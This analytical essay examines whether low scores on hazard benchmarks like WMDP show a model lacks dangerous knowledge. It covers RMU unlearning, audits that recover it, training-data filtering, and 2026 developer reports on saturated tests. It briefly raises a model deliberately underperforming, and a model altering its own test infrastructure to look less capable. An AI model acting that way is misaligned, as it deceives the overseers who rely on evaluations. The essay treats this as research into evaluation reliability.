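The builders couldn't publish questions about how to make a weapon, so they asked about knowledge close to it, such as earlier research a weapon-maker would build on. They dropped anything their reviewers considered sensitive.

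Li and colleagues intended the test mainly to rule out dangerous capability. They write that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse, while one with a high score may still be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. Using the test this way is reasonable if nobody has trained the model to score low. But the test's second use interferes with its first, because successfully lowering a model's score also changes what a low score means, as in the invented example of deliberately lowered scores.

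### How RMU lowers the score

Li and colleagues introduced the test together with a method called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). A language model passes text through a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, that represent the text. RMU changes the activations for hazardous text and is designed to leave other activations unchanged.

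The researchers start with two collections of text. The hazardous one contains biology papers related to the test's questions and material on hacking from the code-sharing site GitHub. The harmless one comes from Wikipedia. The researchers don't train on the test questions, because they want a method that works on a whole subject.

They then pick one layer and a random direction, **u**, which stays the same throughout. Training adjusts the model to make this total as small as possible:

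total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The forget loss is the average squared distance between the model's activations on hazardous text and the point *c* × **u**, where *c* sets the target size of those activations. The retain loss is the average squared distance between the model's new and original activations on harmless text. The number α sets the weight of the retain loss.

Suppose each activation consisted of two numbers instead of thousands. A sentence about virology produces (2, 1) and a sentence from a recipe produces (1, 3). If **u** is (0.6, 0.8) and *c* is 10, the target is (6, 8). The virology sentence starts with a forget loss of 65 (4² + 7²), and training moves its activation toward (6, 8) until the loss is small. The retain loss keeps the recipe sentence's activation near (1, 3). The later layers then receive roughly the same numbers for every virology sentence, so those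 numbers carry little information about what the sentence says.

Li and colleagues tried this on three open models, with these results:

| Model | WMDP biology, before and after | WMDP cybersecurity, before and after | MMLU (general knowledge), before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
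| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

The three older unlearning methods tested on Zephyr-7B lowered the scores less than RMU and did more damage to general knowledge. But RMU also greatly reduced scores on introductory virology and computer security, which the researchers had wanted to keep. After RMU, the model scored 31.2% on 1,273 questions, slightly above the 25% expected by chance. The standard error is about 1.2 percentage points, so this score is about five standard errors too high for pure guessing.

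The researchers also checked whether the knowledge was gone. They had held back 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and Zephyr-7B's accuracy on these fell about as much as on the public ones. Simple classifiers trained to read answers from the model's activations did little better than chance. An automated attempt to get around the unlearning used one question from each subject and produced only gibberish.

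New test items are a good check for memorized answers, but here the model did badly on new items too, because RMU disrupts its answers across the whole subject. The result therefore couldn't show whether the facts were gone or the model could no longer use them. Li and colleagues acknowledged this, noting that RMU changes only three layers and "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

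### Not answering and not knowing

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines precisely what it means to remove a fact from a model. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. In a world where it was founded in 1949, a model would have learned that date instead. If unlearning really removes the date, the finished models from the two worlds should be indistinguishable, apart from random variation in training. If someone could tell from a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) which world it came from, the date is still in there.

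In symbols, with *Y* as the correct answer, θ as the original weights and *U*(θ) as the weights after unlearning, removal means

*I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition works only for facts that a model couldn't guess from other things it knows.

A low test score doesn't establish that a model has lost the knowledge. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in AI agents, observes that methods that change a model's weights generally rely on the assumption that any remaining knowledge will show in its answers to held-out questions. Auditors have tested that assumption by trying to restore the lost accuracy.

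The early audits used small models from 2023 and 2024. They are out of date as a guide to what today's models know, but they settled a good deal about what a low score can mean. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, audited the public RMU version of Zephyr-7B. The original model scored 64.4% on WMDP's biology questions, and the RMU version scored 29.9%. After the audit, the RMU version scored as high as 64.7%, regaining all of the lost accuracy.

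The audit also covered a second unlearning method, negative preference optimization (NPO), and a version of the model trained to refuse questions on these subjects. NPO's score rose from 29.5% to at most 47.4% in the main comparison, although a more extensive audit restored full accuracy there too. The refusal-trained model scored 27.9% before the audit, lower than either unlearned model. The testers counted whichever option it rated most likely, so refusing did not itself lower the score. Someone going by the scores alone would have concluded that this model had the least knowledge of the three, although refusal training isn't thought to erase knowledge.

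Deeb and Roger took more care to ensure that their audit couldn't teach the model the answers it was testing. For facts the model had learned in its original training, all three methods they tried left at least 88% of the accuracy recoverable. Because some correct answers are guesses, the share of knowledge recoverable is somewhat lower. If a model originally scored 64%, then 88% of that is about 56%, which corresponds to roughly 80% of the knowledge.

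They found one exception. When they taught a model made-up birthdays and then had it unlearn them, two of the three methods left less than 35% of the accuracy recoverable, close to what a model that had never seen the birthdays could reach. So unlearning may work on facts a model learned shortly before. Researchers who test their methods on invented facts, as some do, will therefore probably overestimate how well those methods work on real ones.

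### The 2025 audit

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared eight unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B. All eight lowered the model's WMDP biology score from 70% to between 24% and 32%. The researchers then tried to recover the knowledge, first with prompts alone and then by altering the model. The table shows the highest score each approach reached for four of the methods.

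| Method | Score after unlearning | Highest score with prompts alone | Highest score after altering the model | Conversation quality, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

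The method with the lowest score after unlearning had the highest score after the audit. Only Tamper Attack Resistance kept the score low through the audit, but it left a model that could barely hold a conversation.

Prompts raised the Representation Rerouting model's score by only two points, so an ordinary tester who could only prompt the model would have had almost no sign that it could still reach 66% when altered. Like Barnett and Thiergart, Che and colleagues treat the results of prompt-only tests as only a lower bound.

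The scores came back after very little further training, which is hard to explain unless most of the knowledge was still there. Part of the recovered accuracy could be new learning, since some of the auditors' training material covered the same subjects as the test.

An audit may also fail to recover knowledge because the auditors' methods were too weak. Using prompts alone, Che and colleagues brought an RMU model's score back to 34%, while Łucki and colleagues, who designed their prompts with unlearning in mind, reached 54%. The two teams started from different models, so this isn't a clean comparison. Still, an auditor who stopped at 34% could easily have concluded that most of the knowledge was gone.

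Łucki and colleagues found that models that had regained much of their multiple-choice accuracy through prompts didn't always regain the ability to converse, and some gave confident but wrong answers. So the audits show that the models had kept knowledge, but not how much practical help an attacker could get from them.

Li and colleagues can also fairly defend RMU as a safeguard. They designed it for companies that keep their models' weights private and can apply unlearning just before customers use the model. Such a company may not need to erase the knowledge if outsiders can't retrieve it, and Deeb and Roger agree that safety doesn't strictly require full removal. But this defence doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge, and it no longer applies if someone steals the weights or the company publishes them.

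### New methods at the same floor

Researchers have kept producing unlearning methods and judge many of them mainly by the WMDP score. In November 2026 alone, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reported lower biology and cybersecurity scores than RMU and slightly better general knowledge, and *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) reported scores close to chance.

WMDP scores no longer reveal much about which method is best, because they have reached the test's floor, much as Cybench scores reached the ceiling. *SAUL* (August 2026) tuned every method in its comparison to about 25% on WMDP, and the average scores differed by less than half a percentage point. The methods still differed in how much they lowered MMLU scores. One designed to resist relearning left the score at 41.4%, while another left it at 53.5%.

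*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) shows especially clearly that a score can fall without any knowledge being removed. Its method steers Zephyr-7B's activations while the model is running and leaves the weights unchanged, so everything the model had learned is still stored in them. The cybersecurity score falls from 43.1% to 26.5%, slightly lower than RMU's score on the same model, and the MMLU score by less than a point.

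Some researchers also train on the test questions themselves. *EvoMU* (2026) uses WMDP's biology questions as the material to forget, then measures success by how far accuracy on those same questions drops. This is the reverse of ordinary test contamination, because a model could learn to get these particular questions wrong while still answering similar ones correctly. Testing the model on new questions would help check for this.

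A more promising line of work tries to make relearning difficult. In a test of Zephyr-7B, *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) found that relearning raised the biology score of a model unlearned with NPO alone from 26% back to 63%. With the paper's added protection, the score after relearning was only 36%. By the guessing formula, the model knew about half of the answers without the added protection and about 15% with it.

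This result comes from the method's own developers, so it is too early to rely on it. Li and colleagues' checks of RMU were also encouraging, but outsiders who later audited it got worse results. The more independent evidence is unfavorable. In February, *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known unlearning methods and found that none could prevent a model from relearning the biology material, though only some are claimed to do so.

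Relearning tests show how easily someone who already has relevant material could restore the model's ability, which matters a great deal for a model that anyone can download. They don't by themselves show how much knowledge the model retained after unlearning, which is the question Deeb and Roger studied. Most of these papers also use Zephyr-7B, a small model from 2023, so they provide little direct evidence about unlearning in the models that developers now worry about.

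### Why 25% is the wrong target

Another reason a multiple-choice score is a poor measure of ignorance is that people and models can sometimes guess the answer from the way a question is written. Suppose a quiz asks why a bridge collapsed and offers three short answers and one long, carefully qualified one. Someone who knows nothing about bridges will often do well to choose the long one.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) prepared two alternative sets of WMDP biology questions to address this problem. One keeps the multiple-choice format but aims to exclude questions with such shortcuts. The other uses a fill-in format, so a model can't answer by comparing the options.

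Shortcuts make a model look more knowledgeable than it is, and they also raise the score one should expect from a model that really is ignorant. If the wording gives away the answers to 20% of the questions, a model that knows no biology but reads carefully would get those right and guess a quarter of the rest correctly, for a total of 40%. If unlearning lowers the model's score to 25%, it has removed the ability to use those clues as well as the knowledge of biology.

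A model can also easily score 25% without being ignorant of the subject. It will score about that if it always chooses option A and the correct answers are evenly spread, or if its activations on the subject have turned to noise. It could also get that score by deliberately underperforming. Changing the format of the questions can expose some of these cases. Deeb and Roger cite earlier work on a model that had supposedly forgotten the Harry Potter books, where testers recovered some of the information by asking their questions in a different form.

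The score of a similar model that was not trained on the hazardous material is a better target than 25%. Łucki and colleagues call this the gold standard for unlearning, but researchers rarely have such a model because training a second one from scratch is so expensive.

### Models that never learned it

O'Brien and colleagues did train such models. They removed documents from the training data and then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, rather than removing knowledge after training.

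Their filter has two stages. The first checks each document for terms from a blocklist, which another language model had compiled from 24,453 papers associated with WMDP's biology questions. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the total, go straight into the training data. The rest go to a small classifier, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, which separates documents about the hazardous subject from those that merely share some vocabulary with it. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

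The researchers compared a strong and a weak filter. The strong filter skips the classifier and discards everything the blocklist catches, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. The weak filter is just as strict in the main stage but uses the classifier in the final stage, where it discards about 5%. Both filters discard a lot of harmless text, because the researchers preferred that to letting hazardous documents through.

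A model trained on the unfiltered data scored about 50% on WMDP's biology questions. Models trained on filtered data scored much lower, about as low as models with the best safeguards added after training. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

These results resemble the RMU results, but the filtered models differed when the researchers tried to teach them the missing material. Safeguards added after training had typically failed within a few dozen to a few hundred steps of further training. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text, or about 3,000 books at 100,000 tokens each.

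This is good evidence that a low score can sometimes mean the model lacks the knowledge. The researchers know what was in the filtered models' training data, and the unfiltered model shows that the test can detect the knowledge in a model of the same design. If the filtered models had still contained the knowledge, their accuracy should have recovered quickly, as it did in the audits of unlearning.

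The filtered models may also solve a problem with audits that measure how fast a model relearns. Deeb and Roger object that a fast recovery is hard to interpret because nobody knows how fast a model would relearn something it had truly lost. The filtered models never saw the material, so their learning speed provides that baseline. If an unlearned model learns the material much faster than a filtered one, it has probably kept a good part of the knowledge.

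But a model may still be able to use information it hasn't learned. When O'Brien and colleagues put the relevant information in the prompt, as a search tool might, the filtered models could use it. Adding a safeguard that disrupts the model's activations on hazardous subjects helped, but none of the defences they tested withstood an attack that combined supplied information with further training. Attackers usually have internet access, and so do many AI systems. A test without access to documents measures only the knowledge stored in the model, which may be a small part of the help it could give.

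It is also unclear how well filtering would work for much larger models. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training their models once the unfiltered version reached 50%, and the models aren't fluent chatbots or agents. A far more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology. Filtering may be less suited to cybersecurity. Opus 5 wrote exploits without targeted cyber training, which suggests that much of the skill comes from general programming.

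### What a tester would have to show

Before concluding from a lowered score that a model lacks a capability, a tester needs evidence that the test would have detected the knowledge. This requires giving the same questions, in the same format, to a comparable model that has the knowledge and, if possible, to one that never learned it. The second model shows what score to expect without the knowledge, which may well be above 25%.

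The score should stay low when the questions change form and when skilled auditors try to raise it. How hard they should try depends on the threat. If attackers can only ever send prompts, a strong audit with prompts may be enough, but a model that people can download needs an audit that includes changes to the model itself. Che and colleagues argue that audits should go further than the expected attack, as engineers design a building for several times its intended load. Developers should also let outsiders do some of the auditing, and Deeb and Roger recommend that researchers release their unlearned models for that purpose.

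Like red-teaming, an audit needs a positive control, a model known to have the knowledge. Deeb and Roger built one by teaching a model a set of birthdays until it got 98% right, then training it to conceal them, which lowered accuracy to 35% but left the facts in place. Their audit raised accuracy to 83%. They warn that the audit might still miss facts hidden one by one in separate places.

The tester also has to give the model the documents and search tools that an attacker would have. Otherwise, even proof that the model has lost the facts doesn't show whether it could help someone who looks them up.

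For some capabilities, nobody can yet meet this standard. Deeb and Roger's audit requires dividing knowledge into facts that can't be inferred from one another, which they say is hard to do for an ability such as coding. The same problem would arise with exploit writing, so a developer that trained a model to score lower on a suite of cyber tests couldn't use this audit to show that the model had lost the skill.

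## What developers report when their tests are saturated, and what they rely on instead

Developers now seldom have to defend a low score, because their newest models score high on most of the tests built to rule out dangerous skills. Anthropic and OpenAI have been fairly open about this since February 2026. The table lists their main statements and what each company relied on instead.

| Date (2026) | Model and tests | What the developer reported | What it relied on, or did, next |
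|---|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6, AI research tasks (Anthropic) | Roughly at the levels set for ruling out | Staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees |
| February | Claude Opus 4.6, cyber tests (Anthropic) | All saturated, so no longer able to track progress | Plans for harder tests and more monitoring; the policy had no formal cyber threshold |
| February | GPT-5.3-Codex, cyber (OpenAI) | Treated as High, as a precaution | Safeguards for a High model |
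| April | Claude Mythos Preview, Cybench (Anthropic) | No longer sufficiently informative | Tests on real software and a restricted release |
| July | Claude Opus 5, AI research tasks (Anthropic) | The suite no longer showed that capabilities fell short | Daily use, a capability index and internal measures of research speed |
| July | Claude Opus 5, CyberGym (Anthropic) | Saturated and dropped | Newer exploit tests and AISI's cyber ranges |
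| August | GPT-6 Astra in development, cyber (OpenAI) | Could not rule out Critical | Tighter security and a pause in work that fell short of it |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, cyber (OpenAI) | Critical | A release with exploit writing blocked |
| September | Claude Mythos 5.1, biology (Anthropic) | Automated tests necessary but not sufficient | Expert ratings and team exercises |
| November | Claude Mythos 5.2, AI research (Anthropic) | Model alone below the threshold; company declared the threshold met a day later | For the declaration, the overall pace of progress and expected future models |

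OpenAI's cyber decisions all leaned towards caution, so none of them needed a test that could rule a capability out. Anthropic's position on AI research was harder because, until November, it wanted to conclude that its models were below the threshold, and the test suite it had built to support that conclusion had stopped working.

### Anthropic's AI research suite

Anthropic built the suite to rule out any large speed-up of AI research and set thresholds by estimating how many hours a person would need to get the same result.

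In the kernel task, the model speeds up kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on AI chips. Anthropic equates a fourfold speedup with one hour of human work, a 200-fold speedup with eight hours and a 300-fold speedup with 40. In the compiler task, the model writes a program that translates an unfamiliar programming language into something a computer can run, and it has to pass 90% of the complex tests to match 40 hours of human work. In another task, the model speeds up the code that trains a language model, and a fourfold speedup counts as four to eight hours.

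| Task | Opus 4.7 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Highest bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel, best speedup | 372× | 431× | 449× | 300× (40 hours) |
| Forecasting, error (lower is better) | 4.78 | 4.51 | 5.68 | below 5.3 (40 hours) |
| Language-model training, speedup | 51× | 70× | 69× | 4× (4–8 hours) |
| Harder version of the training task | – | 8.4× | 14.2× | 4× (4–8 hours) |
| Training a four-legged robot, score | 24.7 | 29.6 | 31.3 | 12 (4 hours) |
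| Compiler, complex tests passed | 70% | 85% | 81% | 90% (40 hours) |

Opus 5 did not meet two of these thresholds, the ones for forecasting and the compiler. The forecasting result offers little reassurance, because the older Opus 4.7 had met that threshold.

The kernel score is so far above the highest bar that converting it into hours of human work is no longer very meaningful. Between the 8-hour and 40-hour bars, five times as much work yields 1.5 times the speed. If that relation continued, a person would need about 200 hours to reach a 449-fold speedup. But the hardware must limit the speedup at some point, and that point can't be determined from the bars.

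The suite's thresholds represent at most a week of one person's work, and every task gives the model a number to improve. Research staff also have to decide which number is worth improving, often over months. A model could therefore pass the whole suite and still be unable to replace Anthropic's researchers, so a pass is weak evidence that it can.

Anthropic tried to leave room for higher scores by using a harder version of the training task, which starts from code that someone has already optimised and has a neutral prompt. Mythos 5 and Opus 5 practically tied on the original version, but on the harder one Opus 5 achieved 1.7 times Mythos 5's speedup. This made the task useful again for comparing models, but it still couldn't rule out dangerous capability because both models easily exceeded the fourfold threshold.

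The results also depend on the scaffold, the software that organises a model's work and gives it tools. In February, Anthropic reported that an experimental scaffold more than doubled Opus 4.6's result on the kernel task. Opus 5's result of 449 comes from the standard scaffold, so it may not be the best the model can do.

### Asking the staff

When Opus 4.6 roughly reached the suite's cutoffs, Anthropic surveyed 16 of its employees. Its threshold at the time was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. None of the 16 believed Opus 4.6 could do this with current or near-future tools, but some thought the model might already be close with sufficiently powerful scaffolding.

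The survey covered only 16 people. If 17% of all the staff who might have been asked thought Opus 4.6 could do the job, a random sample of 16 would still include none of them about 5% of the time. The bigger problem, which a larger sample wouldn't fix, is that respondents gave opinions about a model nobody had yet tried to use as a full replacement for a colleague.

METR (2026) concluded that the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It objected to the sample size and to the granularity and framing of the questions. It also cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. In a trial METR published in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had slowed them down by 19%. Those tools are long out of date, but there is no obvious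 reason to think people have become better at judging their own speed.

METR also objected that AI might speed up research substantially well before it could automate a whole job. No survey of this kind could answer that objection, because all sixteen respondents could be right that a model can't replace a junior researcher even if it already makes every junior researcher much faster.

### Watching the staff work

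By July, Anthropic was giving the most weight to its employees' daily use of its models. Employees had worked with Opus 5 extensively before release, and Anthropic didn't think the model was close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers, "especially relatively senior ones".

People who use a model for weeks see it lose track of a goal, polish details that don't matter or spend hours checking work it hasn't done yet. The suite's short tasks may never reveal these failures. But Anthropic decides which observations count, and it hasn't published what staff would have to see before it concluded that a model could replace them. The remark about senior staff also leaves unclear whether the model could replace junior staff. Anthropic's February threshold concerned only junior staff, but by July the company had replaced it with one about its entire research staff, so the February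 and July answers can't be compared.

Anthropic also looked at how much its staff chose to use Opus 5. The company would have expected them to use it more than they did if it had been a bigger practical advance than its small lead over Mythos 5 suggested. That reasoning is sound but limited, because adoption also depends on price, speed and habit, and staff who already had Mythos 5 may have had little reason to switch to a model of about the same strength.

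Self-reported productivity gains are larger. Researchers spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees with access to the best internal model said in informal polls and interviews that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. A few months earlier, with Mythos 5, they had reported half that multiple. Yet METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at only 1.9 times their earlier rate.

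Both figures can be right. Suppose AI makes 52% of the work 6 times as fast and leaves the other 48% unchanged. The whole then takes 0.48 + 0.52/6, or about 0.57, of the original time, a speedup of about 1.8. If AI instead makes that 52% 12 times as fast, the overall speedup rises only to about 1.9. So staff could truthfully report that their productivity had doubled while the company as a whole hardly sped up. They could also be overestimating, as the programmers did in 2025, and the polls can't show which.

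### Measuring the pace with an index

Anthropic's other main substitute is an index, adapted from Epoch AI's, that combines many benchmarks into one score per model. The index can keep rising after some tests saturate, as long as others still separate the models. If the line through successive models' scores gets steeper, AI progress is speeding up, whatever the cause.

Opus 5 scored 162.1 on the index, with a 95% interval from 158.0 to 167.3, and Mythos 5 scored 161.3. Anthropic considers the two indistinguishable, which is fair given such wide intervals. It therefore treated Opus 5 as a non-frontier model and excluded it when calculating whether the line had steepened, although its score was nominally the highest Anthropic had measured. Anthropic saw no further acceleration beyond the jump that came with Mythos Preview, but called the result inconclusive.

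Leaving out the unreleased models made more difference than leaving out one model, which probably had little effect. METR included several internal models in its assessment, three of which finished training between July and October, and found that scores since October 2025 had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could have seen a steady pace with a single jump at Mythos. Outsiders who follow releases therefore get the warning late. They also can't recompute Anthropic's version of the index, because it relies on internal benchmark results.

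A steeper line also doesn't show why progress sped up. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason, and attributed most of the acceleration by October to AI. How much the cause matters depends on how one reads Anthropic's policy. The policy's test is whether progress has sped up dramatically for reasons that likely relate to automated research, and on that reading nearly all of the 1.9-fold speedup counts. For Opus 5, however, Anthropic looked for a sustained doubling attributable to AI. If AI caused 60% of the extra speed, AI alone would have raised the pace to only 1.54 times the old rate (1 + 0.6 × 0.9). At the top of METR's interval, the same share would be enough for a doubling (1 + 0.6 × 1.8 ≈ 2.1).

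Anthropic also measures research speed internally by combining productivity estimates with records of use and output. In July it said these measures showed a meaningful acceleration, but less than a doubling, mostly in carrying out engineering work and less in research judgement. It publishes little of this for competitive reasons.

### Experts, customers and outside testers

For biology, Anthropic has relied increasingly on exercises with specialists. In one set of exercises for Mythos 5.2, participants had 16 hours to work on a scenario about either bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, or rare-earth elements. According to system card passages quoted by Mowshowitz, graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to produce the same reports without the model, compared with 8.4 days for reports produced with Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought the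 task would have been impossible in the time allowed without the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was poor at identifying which ideas were new.

An exercise like this can detect whether a plan holds up under expert review, which the automated tests miss. But the time saved nearly doubled in one generation, while feasibility stayed low. If low feasibility is what protects the world, a developer needs to know what feasibility score would be alarming, and Anthropic hasn't given one. Mowshowitz doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance.

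Customers are another source of evidence, at least for cyber capabilities. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities on a newer Anthropic benchmark, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5. That test is already close to saturated, and the training data may include accounts of the vulnerabilities. Mozilla's experience is stronger evidence. One of its engineers said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results at finding Firefox vulnerabilities, even though earlier rounds had left fewer and subtler bugs. He was speaking as a close partner of Anthropic, and the two scanning campaigns may have differed in effort, but Mozilla has its own reasons to care whether the bugs are real.

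Outside testers matter partly because developers may use the model being tested to help run their own tests. Under time pressure, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to debug the infrastructure for its own tests and analyse the results. The company thought the risk was small because it had found no sign of dangerous goals in the model, but it conceded that staff might come to accept code changes they didn't fully understand. A model could use such changes to make itself look less capable than it is.

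METR has been willing to contradict Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had published its conclusion that Opus 5 was below the threshold on 24 July.

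METR's review appeared about 16 weeks after the date it examined, so it could correct the record but not influence the release. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but readers have to take much of its work on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. The redactions matter more because much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and nobody else can check METR's.

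In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster. This is a serious argument, since a race would make the risk worse. But the same argument would also justify redacting a future assessment with an alarming conclusion, leaving the public with little beyond METR's word. A second group of reviewers could partly address this problem by examining the unredacted evidence and saying whether they reached the same conclusion.

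### Judgement without preset bars

A common complaint is that the companies' documents no longer support their conclusions. METR said this about Anthropic's February risk report, and noted that the report relied heavily on evidence Anthropic hadn't published, including the research suites, the monitoring for signs of acceleration and the staff survey.

Mowshowitz has made a broader version of the complaint throughout the year. He thought, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, that Anthropic was right to release that model but that its process was breaking down and might well get Opus 5 wrong. By November, he was describing close calls on thresholds as "a function of vibes", in which the company gathers a lot of data and then decides by feel. He added that this mostly produces good decisions.

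If METR's review is a fair guide, his worry about Opus 5 was half right. Risk from the models of that period was low, as Anthropic had said, but it is much less clear whether they were below the threshold.

Anthropic could reply that preset thresholds weren't much better. If it had followed its thresholds for AI research, it would have had to treat Opus 4.6 as a possible replacement for a researcher, though none of 16 colleagues thought it was one. Judgement, which experts use to assess safety in many fields, can also take in evidence that nobody planned for, such as a model's habit of getting lost in its own checks.

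A preset bar commits the developer before it knows the result. Without one, a company that wants to release a model can decide how much each new piece of evidence counts after seeing which way it points. Under the original logic, a model that passed a rule-out test had to be treated as possibly dangerous. When the developer then looks for other reasons to think the model lacks the dangerous capability, the burden of proof shifts to those who think the model has it.

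Comparisons between models can hide how much developers rely on judgement instead of test results. In May, Anthropic based its overall conclusion about Opus 4.8 on the finding that the model did not advance beyond the company's most capable one. It reasoned similarly about Opus 5 and Mythos 5 in biology, and so skipped the more expensive studies. This is sensible if the stronger model was assessed thoroughly, but if that assessment was itself a judgement call, the same uncertainty applies to each later model, with no new evidence to reduce it.

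The thresholds are not fixed either. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz takes the policies that set them seriously but not literally, and expects a developer to reword a threshold if a model technically crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He may well be right, and rewording would sometimes be sensible. But a threshold can't serve as a warning if the developer changes it when a model reaches it.

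The doubling condition for AI research is the best counterexample in Anthropic's policy because it contains a number that outsiders could test. Mowshowitz reports that METR's Ajeya Cotra, after reading her colleagues' assessment, wrote that the threshold for dramatic acceleration appeared to have been crossed already. People can argue over whether the right figure is 1.5 or 2.8, and over how much of it AI caused, but they are at least arguing about a measurement. Anthropic could make its other substitutes testable too by stating in advance what feasibility score, or what share of surveyed staff, would change its conclusion.

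### When assuming the worst stops helping

The companies' best defence is that they often don't need to know exactly what a model can do. If a test can't rule out a capability, the developer can assume the model has it and apply the safeguards. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.3-Codex and then with Astra, although it somewhat hindered OpenAI's own work. Google DeepMind builds a similar safety margin into its framework by setting alert thresholds below its critical capability levels. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but had not reached the critical level.

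Anthropic took the same approach to its AI research threshold in February. At the time, crossing it would have required security measures that Opus 4.6 already had and a written case that the company had dealt with the risks from a model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic prepared a report to that standard anyway, so that compliance wouldn't depend on a difficult, subjective judgement. This was a good decision, and it required little extra work because only the report was new.

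Assuming that a model has a dangerous capability, as a precaution, is harder when the necessary safeguards are expensive or don't exist. Anthropic assumes that its recent models have CB-1 capabilities, for which it has filters and access controls. For CB-2, it instead argues that each model falls short, even though it has admitted since Opus 4.6 that ruling out the higher level of biological risk was less clear than it would like. The evidence is uncertain in both cases, and Anthropic seems to treat them differently at least partly because of what the assumption would oblige it to do.

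A model's exact level of capability still matters when safeguards are in place. Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse a model and the filters stop 99% of them, so ten get through. If each of those ten has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1%. If a better model raises each person's chance to 1 in 10, the overall chance rises to about 65% with the same filters. These numbers are invented, but they show why a developer that already assumes its model is above the threshold still needs tests that can distinguish a model slightly above it from one far above it. A saturated suite can't do that, and a company that considers the question settled has less reason to pay for a new one.

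Assuming a model is dangerous and adding safeguards hardly works for automated research. The danger there is how fast the developer's own staff make progress using the model, so filters on customers' requests don't matter. The two safeguards that Anthropic's policy required in February, the security measures and the written case, would not have changed that speed. To act on the assumption that a model was dangerously accelerating research, a developer would have to slow its own research.
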